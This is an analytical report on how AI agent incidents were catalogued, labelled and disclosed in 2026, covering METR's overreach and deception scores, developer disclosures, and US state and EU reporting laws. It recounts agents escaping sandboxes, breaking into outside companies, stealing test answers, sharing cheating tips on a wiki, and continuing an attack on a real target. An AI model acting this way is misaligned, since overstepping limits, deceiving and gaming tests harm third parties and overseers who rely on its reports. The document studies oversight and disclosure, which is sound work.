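METR scores every incident for overreach and for deception. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. An agent can overreach without deceiving anyone, for example by borrowing a colleague's password and mentioning this in its final report. If it skips a test the user asked for and reports a pass, it has deceived the user but stayed within its permissions.

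Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then places each incident within its tier. Seven of the 44 incidents come from that model's own documentation, so it probably helps grade its own behaviour, much as OpenAI's models sort news about OpenAI for the OECD.

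In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. METR concluded that agents generally did these things to finish a hard task, or to appear to finish it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

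METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests of models companies had shared with it. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which the company releases with its models to describe how they behaved in testing, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last 2 anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, which deals with one of the objections Summerfield and colleagues raised about research on scheming.

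The 24 incidents from company documents count against a strong version of the deterrence claim, because the developers themselves supplied the evidence of agent behaviour that METR describes as deliberate and often deceptive. But Anthropic wrote its system cards before METR added their contents to the catalogue. The cards show that Anthropic was willing to describe misbehaviour in its own technical documents, where it controlled the wording and context. They are weaker evidence of how it would act if it expected an outsider to score every example for deception.

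The catalogue also makes the most open company's agents look the worst behaved, because its counts depend heavily on how much each company writes down. It drew seven times as many incidents from Anthropic's documents as from OpenAI's, and none from public documents by Google or Meta. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or never reported. Its own 18 cases are not a representative sample, because it chose the most interesting from more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated.

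Anthropic therefore has a reason to disclose less in its next system cards. Researchers could check whether this happens by comparing cards from before and after the catalogue appeared, though a drop in reported incidents might also mean that newer models misbehaved less.

The companies behind the two anonymous incidents let METR list the cases as overreach or deception, but not under their own names. This suggests a refinement of the deterrence claim, that companies may want to avoid the combination of a harsh label and their name. Two cases can't establish this, and METR doesn't explain why the companies asked for anonymity or whether they would otherwise have refused.

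### How much control companies keep

The catalogue grew out of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which the companies could not veto.

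However, METR let each participating company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out after seeing METR's findings. METR says it offered this option because it needed good working relationships with companies, so it presumably expected that some of them might want it.

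Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR noted this in the public report only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The public report is therefore likely to be somewhat more favourable to the participants than METR's private files, though METR stands by its conclusions.

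Two later reviews allow a rough comparison of what a developer chooses to withhold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR what Anthropic had written about the risk from its own models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, although METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

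On this evidence, Anthropic protects its commercial secrets more carefully than its reputation for alignment. But the comparison is uneven. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so their review probably contained few raw details for the company to remove. The review also covered misalignment risk in general, which is less embarrassing than an account of a particular customer's loss.

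OpenAI let outsiders investigate a particular incident after the Hugging Face break-in. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

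The limits on the inquiry drew more criticism than the redactions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI set the inquiry's terms, which excluded a separate compromise of the company's own infrastructure. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, who also objected to calling AI catastrophes "accidents", told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. A developer with that much control can accept the word "misalignment" and still decide how much of the evidence to release.

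### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic named a cause for its own evaluation incidents and then revised it. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the break-ins at three outside organisations as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) The company said it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

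By the end of August, Anthropic had added to that explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September, it disclosed a fourth incident and published a detailed alignment assessment, describing the models' actions as misaligned.

The assessment describes the two alignment problems as biased reasoning, in which the model disregarded or misread signs that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic did not consider these a new kind of misalignment because it had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards. It also stressed that no model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

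The first explanation had relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later tested this by restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they were given. In the case that most worried the researchers, involving Claude Mythos 5, clearer evidence that the setting was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

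Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. An outside editor would have had little chance of finding the mistake, because the experiments required access to the models and the full transcripts, and took weeks of work by people who knew both.

This counts somewhat against the deterrence claim, because Anthropic had already given the public a milder explanation and replaced it with a more damaging one. Outside pressure may have contributed, since an overly mild diagnosis might not have lasted long under independent review. Anthropic was already discussing such a review with METR in July, and by September it had signed an agreement that gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff.

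The AI Incident Database created a separate entry for each of the three July incidents. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) lists 16 reports, including Anthropic's posts of 30 July and 9 September as company responses. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026) follows the same pattern. Like the entry on Hugging Face, neither shows a cause label, so readers must open the reports to find the two explanations.

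The OECD monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), appeared on 1 September, the day after Anthropic first named the alignment problems. Its machine-written rationale attributes the incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The deterrence argument assumes that outsiders will choose a harsher label than the developer wants. In this case the OECD's label was milder than Anthropic's own account, and it understated the cause even though Anthropic had published the missing part of the explanation.

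### What prompted each disclosure

Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, identified the three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. In the disclosure model, a company that is unlikely to be exposed stays silent, so Anthropic's decision to publish looks like a counterexample.

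However, the model does not account for the effect of a rival's disclosure. OpenAI had just admitted to something that sounded worse, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to be candid. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report and then listed the differences between the two cases. Anthropic had found its incidents through its own review, and its models had used an open internet connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. Anthropic's testing partner also knew about the incidents, and complete secrecy was no longer possible once the victims had been contacted. Anthropic also believed at the time that the cause was mainly operational, so it was not yet deciding whether to disclose what it considered a serious alignment failure.

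By contrast, OpenAI confirmed an earlier episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan. Its agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they exchanged tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to the agents. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on staff.

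After the story came out, OpenAI called the episode misalignment, said it resembled cases the company had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. Fear of the label is a weak explanation for OpenAI's silence about the wiki until early September, because it had already accepted the same label for the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August. The company may have wanted to avoid a second damaging story.

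Its statement also suggests that the label can harm companies less as they use it more. The first company to admit to misalignment has to explain what the word means and why customers should not worry. After several admissions, a company can use the same word to suggest that a new incident is familiar and needs no separate announcement. The added cost of a misalignment label, L in the disclosure model, could therefore shrink over time.

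The order of events was as follows.

| Disclosure in 2026 | What came first | Developer's first public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 21 July | The victim published its own account | A security incident |
| Anthropic on three test incidents, 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure | Mainly an operational failure |
| OpenAI on the German wiki, early September | A Reuters report | Misalignment |
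| OpenAI's six further reports, 16 September | A promise made after the wiki story | Misalignment |

The six reports came with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour. The use of "misalignment" in the title suggests that avoiding the word was not OpenAI's main concern. Still, an event outside the company preceded every disclosure in the table. Anthropic's system cards are the main exception to this pattern, because they are published when a model is released and can include an incident without pressure from a victim, a journalist or a rival.

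Outside evaluators can also publish incidents first, in which case the developer does not decide whether they become public. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes traces of agent activity that researchers and volunteers find on the open internet. One post from October describes agents that tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs and names the models involved. Another describes a possible new agent task but lists the model and operator as unknown, so even a public trace may not identify a company.

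Some other developers have had much less coverage. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists one report for a case in which Google's Gemini reportedly got into three companies' protected systems, compared with 16 for each of Anthropic's July incidents. In a similar case, according to the database, Meta had not publicly confirmed which model was responsible or given a full account. A company that explains an incident at length gives journalists more to write about, so the number of reports does not show which incident was worse.

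Disclosing an incident also draws political scrutiny, and can lead to questions about other incidents that a company would prefer not to discuss. On 30 September METR's president told a Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing's title began with "Rogue AI", which is harsher than any cause label in the main databases. Two members of the House of Representatives had also asked OpenAI after the break-in whether it knew of similar cases. One of them said that the company refused to answer.

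Developers also get some credit for candour. The newsletter thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build safeguards and for describing the problem in detail, even though it regarded the models' behaviour as a classic alignment failure. A developer might accept that mix of praise and criticism from well-informed readers and still worry about how others would react.

These cases are limited as evidence because someone eventually disclosed all of them. If a label deterred a company from disclosing an incident at all, the incident would not appear in METR's catalogue, AIID or the press. A better test would compare the same developers' reporting before and after a database introduced a misalignment label, with help from an outsider who knew how many incidents had occurred. METR came close to having that knowledge during its 2026 assessment, but the companies had the right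 to withdraw silently. That right would weaken such a study because the companies most worried about the label could leave.

### Medical devices and the choice of category

Older reporting systems have a longer record of how people respond to the categories on a form. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare 11 of these systems in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* to work out how the United States should collect reports about AI. Medical devices are a useful comparison because their manufacturers must report harm and also choose how to classify it.

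The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes medical device reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must by law report certain events, while patients and doctors can report voluntarily. A manufacturer states on the form whether an event involved a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. The FDA routinely reviews reports filed as deaths, but a report in a milder category may get less attention.

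In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*, Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues (2021) compared these categories with the reports' written descriptions. They used software to search for wording that suggested a patient had died and checked a sample by hand. They estimated that roughly 31,000 reports describing a death were filed under another category, such as injury or malfunction.

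If an infusion pump delivers too much of a drug and the patient dies, the manufacturer might tick "malfunction" and mention the death only in the description. It might want to avoid attention, it might believe that the patient's illness was the real cause, or an employee might have misunderstood the form. Readers cannot tell from the figure of 31,000 which explanation applies, so it does not prove that manufacturers were hiding deaths, but it does show that a legal duty to report an event does not guarantee that the event will be categorized accurately.

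An AI developer could likewise meet a duty to report and still tick "malfunction" for an agent that worked around a prohibition. This would have much the same effect as announcing an incident without giving its cause does in the disclosure model.

However, MAUDE's categories are easier to check than a misalignment label. They record outcomes such as death and injury, and a hospital normally knows whether a patient died. Labelling an incident as misalignment requires an explanation of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to settle on one for its own models. Lalani and colleagues could also find the misfiled deaths because someone had mentioned them in the text. If a developer reports only that an agent "exceeded its permissions", a later researcher may find nothing in the description that suggests misalignment.

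### Aviation and protection for people who report

In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA itself can't punish anyone. Its analysts read each report, sometimes phone the person who sent it, and remove identifying details before adding any report to the public collection.

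If a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports since 1976 and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. This is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes under the right conditions. Some of the reports are self-interested, because a pilot who suspects a violation can file one for some protection against a penalty. Those reports are still useful to an engineer who wants to know why several crews misread the same chart.

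As with AI incident databases, the number of reports doesn't measure how often mistakes occur. A pilot who fears punishment has more reason to file a report than one who noticed a confusing sign and landed safely. Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary systems can have missing and incomplete reports even when they protect the people who use them.

### Which lessons apply to AI labels

The evidence from MAUDE applies most directly to systems where developers label their own incidents. Outsiders choose the labels in the main AI databases, so a developer cannot simply pick a milder one. But outsiders may repeat a developer's early explanation after the developer has abandoned it, as the OECD monitor's entry on Anthropic suggests.

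ASRS is better evidence about the effects of punishment and naming than about the effects of labels. Its success suggests that protection from punishment can bring in reports that people would otherwise withhold, which is consistent with the two anonymous incidents in METR's catalogue. AIID, by contrast, publishes companies' names and, according to Gailmard and colleagues, offers reporters no formal protection. If a developer is reluctant to appear there, it would be hard to tell how much of that reluctance comes from the misalignment label rather than from being listed at all.

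Removing a name protects a pilot much better than it protects an AI company. Hundreds of thousands of people could have sent any given report to NASA, whereas only four companies took part in METR's assessment. A random guess at which one supplied an anonymous incident would be right a quarter of the time, and a single detail about the model or product could identify the company.

Aviation reporting also differs because pilots describe their own mistakes and can say whether they acted deliberately. A developer reporting misalignment describes an agent's actions, which may be goal-directed even if the developer's part in them was accidental. Anthropic did not mean to connect its tests to the internet, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued an attack after recognising that its target was real. A rule that protected only inadvertent events, as in aviation, would cover that incident only if it referred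 to the developer's intention and not the model's behaviour.

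## How labels bear on legal duties to report incidents

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report any "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident the laws list depend on harm. A cause label hardly matters for these, since a company has to report a death whether its model was scheming or had broken down. The fourth kind depends on whether a model deceived its developer, so the company has to work out what its model was doing before it knows whether it has to report.

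### What the state laws cover

The definition comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York uses the same list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as does Illinois in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. A critical safety incident is any of these:

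1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

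A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the developer would probably have to report it only if the deception clause, the last item on the list of reportable incidents, applied.

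| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
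| First public summary of reports due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

Of the three state laws, only California's could have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in when it happened in July 2026. California's SB 53 applied from the start of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Many of its duties start in 2028, but Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, lists incident reporting among those that begin in January 2027.

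The duty to report covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, so a smaller company that trained such a model would have to report an incident but could not be fined under these provisions for failing to report it.

All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year. This should make it less risky for developers to admit to misalignment, since journalists cannot obtain the reports through a records request and database editors cannot copy their wording. But California's attorney general can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and an exemption from public records requests does not by itself keep a document out of a lawsuit.

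### What a report contains

California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York and Illinois provide for the same four items, and none of the three states has a field for the cause.

For the three kinds of incident that depend on harm, a company can complete the form without explaining its model's behaviour. It can write that a person died after the company lost control of a model, without saying why. Under the deception clause, the company has to make a claim about the model's behaviour to explain why the incident qualifies. It has to write, in effect, that its own model deceived it to get past its safeguards, which is a harsher label than "misalignment".

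SB 53 does not use the word "misalignment". In the bill's opening findings, the California Legislature lists loss of control among the catastrophic risks that come "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". When an agent escapes on its own initiative, no person is using it maliciously, so the escape would have to count as a malfunction under that wording. The findings do not set reporting requirements, but they suggest legislators were not trying to separate misalignment from other technical failures.

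Earlier versions of these laws covered more incidents. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments limited the reporting of stolen weights or a loss of control to cases that lead to death or injury. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, as described by National Law Review, listed the escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also listed a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That came much closer to a duty to report misalignment. The Hugging Face break-in would have fitted the older New York list fairly easily, because the test environment was a technical control and it failed.

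### The deception clause and the Hugging Face break-in

Within days of OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether the company had to report it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* concludes that it arguably did not. They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require actual harm, which left the deception clause.

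The clause first requires deceptive techniques against the developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define, particularly if it depends on what an agent intended. On another reading, the agents just used every available means to solve the task. The public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

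In METR's terms, which have no legal force, breaking out of a sandbox is overreach, while presenting stolen answers as honest work would be deception. The clause covers only deception of the developer, so an agent that forges a customer's approval would fall outside it, because the agent has deceived the customer. Most of the incidents CLTR gathered from users' screenshots would therefore also fall outside the clause, even if every screenshot were genuine.

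The model must also have used deception "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena do not discuss this requirement separately, but the wording seems to require something close to goal-directed behaviour. An agent that rewrites its log so that the monitor will miss a dangerous command has done what the clause describes, whereas an agent has malfunctioned if a bug garbles its log and the monitor misses the command as a result.

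OpenAI's agents certainly got past a control, since they left an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. But they did it by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which didn't require deceiving anyone. Stealing the answers is a better example of deception, but it is less clear that this subverted a control. A test score is arguably part of a developer's controls if the company uses it to decide whether a model is safe to release, and much less so if the score is only for research.

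The third condition is that the behaviour happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were being evaluated on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met, because the test was meant to elicit offensive hacking skills on a set task, not an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a test which rewards models for breaking into systems, with some safeguards switched off, was bound to elicit this kind of behaviour. Whether the condition is met depends on how broadly a lawyer defines "this behavior". A company could widen the exception by describing the purpose of its evaluations vaguely, so a regulator has good reason to request the test plan.

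Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The break-in caused little financial damage and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. They accept that autonomous hacking makes the possible consequences of an agent's actions more severe, but so do most improvements in AI capability.

There is also a reasonable argument that the clause covered the break-in. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The break-in involved both, though not on the scale the definition requires. But the clause requires evidence of an increased risk, which need not mean that a catastrophe nearly happened. A regulator could argue that the agents supplied that evidence by finding an unknown flaw and using it against a company with no part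 in the test. No court has settled the point.

A company can think each of the four conditions is more likely than not to be met and still conclude that it probably owes no report. If its lawyers gave each condition a 70 per cent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all four were met would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. These percentages are invented, and in practice the conditions overlap.

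OpenAI published its detailed explanation in late August, after Arnold and Llerena had written their analysis. By calling the models' actions "misaligned", OpenAI did not concede any of the four conditions, because a model can be misaligned without deceiving anyone. Under California's law, a developer therefore takes on fairly little legal risk by using the word "misaligned" in public, but could take on much more by using "deceptive". This may be part of why developers have been willing to use "misaligned", although nobody has shown that legal advice influenced their choice.

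If OpenAI's 15-day reporting period had started on 21 July, when it announced that the agents were its own, it would have ended on 5 August, three weeks before the company published its misalignment diagnosis. OpenAI could argue that the period starts only when it discovers that an event is a critical safety incident, which would let a slow investigation postpone the deadline. The New York and Illinois laws leave less room for this argument because their 72-hour periods can start once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred. All three laws let a company correct an early report, so it does not have to be certain of the cause before filing.

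California's AI incident reports are confidential, so nobody outside OpenAI and the government can easily tell whether the company filed one. Even a filed report might not have explained much, because the statutory form does not require any of the details that Arnold and Llerena say outsiders needed, including the prompts and incentives the agents received, how hard the sandbox was to escape, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

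### Whether deception should be a condition

Arnold and Llerena think a finding of deception or loss of control should be enough to trigger a report, even if nobody has been hurt. They do not think either finding should be necessary, because a report should help officials find out whether an incident involved deception. Requiring the finding first would be like requiring people to report a fire only after the building's owner had established arson.

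Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on how much an incident could change what the government or the public believes about AI risks. Reports would cover unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. The Hugging Face break-in qualifies on all of these grounds, however its cause is labeled. Since the current reports are short, they think that a company could reasonably file them for a wider range of events, and that legislators could keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

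This would give developers less reason to argue about labels, but they could still dispute whether an incident was "unexpected". After Reuters exposed the German wiki episode, OpenAI said it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. A developer could similarly argue that its latest misaligned agent was not unexpected. Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of event to become less important to report as people understand them better, and they want regulators to have the power to adjust the rules. Someone would then have to decide when misalignment no longer counted as unexpected.

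Responding to a proposal for a federal AI incident database, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that sweeping reporting requirements would be cumbersome for developers and could produce information that is not very useful. He is quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) as preferring a focus on "critical incidents involving very specific capabilities". He did not mention misalignment labels.

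Thierer's objection is stronger against a duty to report all misalignment than against the proposal he was discussing. Reward hacking is common in current models, and according to Gary Marcus, developers were already reviewing tens of thousands of agent incidents. If each one required a report, officials would spend most of their time on agents cheating on coding exercises. Thierer's alternative could still cover the Hugging Face break-in, because autonomous hacking is a specific and dangerous capability.

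The proposal's supporters also want to require less reporting than the phrase "broad mandate" suggests. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the nonprofit behind the proposal, told Bloomberg Government that reporting should be mandatory for events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. A company could probably have chosen not to report the Hugging Face break-in under those terms, so Thierer's narrower rule might have required more in this case.

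Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting burdens companies and suggest ways to reduce that burden. Companies could put most events in periodic reports, and in an emergency they could send a brief notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, companies that explain themselves attract more scrutiny than those that do not. Companies could combine and anonymise some reports so that those that investigate most diligently do not suffer for what they find.

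### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act bases providers' reporting duties on harm. Under Article 3, an "incident or malfunctioning" involving an AI system counts as serious if it causes, even indirectly, death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer cannot avoid the definition by showing that its model did not malfunction, because "incident" also covers cases without a malfunction.

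Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers generally have up to 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must report once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They therefore have to consider whether the system caused the harm, but they don't need to know why it behaved as it did. Article 73 does not mention loss of control or misalignment.

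The European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025. The article was originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026. A provisional agreement in May postponed several deadlines for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028, according to TechStory. Because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules start.

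The agreement did not delay the separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the language models behind most agents. Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, says that providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks these providers must address. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

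A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out how providers can meet this duty. It comes closer than any of the laws to requiring a cause label. A signatory's report should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The code also describes misalignment with human intent as one possible source of loss of control. But the company writes the root cause analysis itself and does not have to choose from a fixed list of causes.

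| Rule | What triggers a report | Does the report need a cause? | Does the rule mention loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, harm-based kinds | Death, injury or catastrophe | No | Yes, where it causes death or injury |
| State laws, deception clause | The model's behaviour and the risk it reveals | In effect, since the company must explain why the clause applies | Indirectly, through the definition of catastrophic risk |
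| AI Act, Articles 3 and 73 | Serious harm | Only whether the system caused the harm | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident | Yes, a root cause analysis | Yes, as a systemic risk |

The European approach mostly separates the decision to report an incident from the explanation of its cause. A company that sees an incident has caused serious harm can report it first and investigate its model's behaviour afterwards. But misaligned behaviour that harms nobody can go unreported, including the near misses that would give the earliest warning.

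The Hugging Face break-in may not have been a serious incident as the EU defines the term. Nobody was hurt, and it is debatable whether a data theft counts as "serious harm to property". Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI filed a report anyway, though this claim comes from a consultancy's website and needs some caution. If the claim is correct, a large developer chose to report in a doubtful case, which suggests that a confidential report was less burdensome than a dispute with the regulator.

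### A public label as evidence that a report was due

A regulator could find a database entry labelled as misalignment and ask the developer why it had not filed a report. There is no published case of this yet. Where the duty to report depends on harm, the label would add very little, because a death matters whatever cause the entry lists.

A label could help somewhat more under the deception clause, but the existing labels do not match the law very well. MIT's subdomain 7.1 includes reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, neither of which requires deception, so an official who treated every 7.1 entry as a possible critical safety incident would overclaim on most of them. METR's deception scores are closer to what the clause requires, but METR counts deception of users as well as developers. Several of its incidents also came from documents that the companies had already published.

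Members of the public can also confidentially report critical safety incidents to California through a portal linked from *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page run by the state's emergency services office (Cal OES). A researcher who found a worrying case in AIID could send it to the state with an explanation of why it qualifies. The office must review developers' reports, but only "may" review those from the public. Cal OES would presumably take a submission with logs or screenshots more seriously than one that relied on a classifier's label.

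A label might also cast doubt on what a company has told the public. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a developer publicly blames a software bug, while outside researchers label the same incident deceptive misalignment. The disagreement could prompt the attorney general to compare the public statement with the company's internal findings, though it would not show that the developer had lied. Anthropic's first account of its July incidents turned out to be too mild, and an honest mistake of that kind would probably fall within the exception.

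The New York law preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Even if a public database labeled an incident as misalignment, the company could still blame a customer's instructions or a contractor's faulty test environment.

Employees are probably better sources than databases because they may have seen the logs. California protects staff whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities. The European Commission has also launched a whistleblower tool, according to Fortune (2026).

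### What prompted the inquiries of 2026

A label could also lead to an investigation even if it did not prove that a company had failed to file a required report. The known inquiries into the summer's incidents do not seem to have started this way.

The OECD monitor's late August entry on the break-outs at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mentions an official investigation by Alabama and attributes it to the incidents themselves. Nothing in the entry suggests that Alabama's officials relied on the monitor, AIID or any other database. The investigation instead influenced the entry, whose AI-generated rationale cites it as confirmation that the event was serious and had caused harm.

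The European inquiry is better documented. On 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

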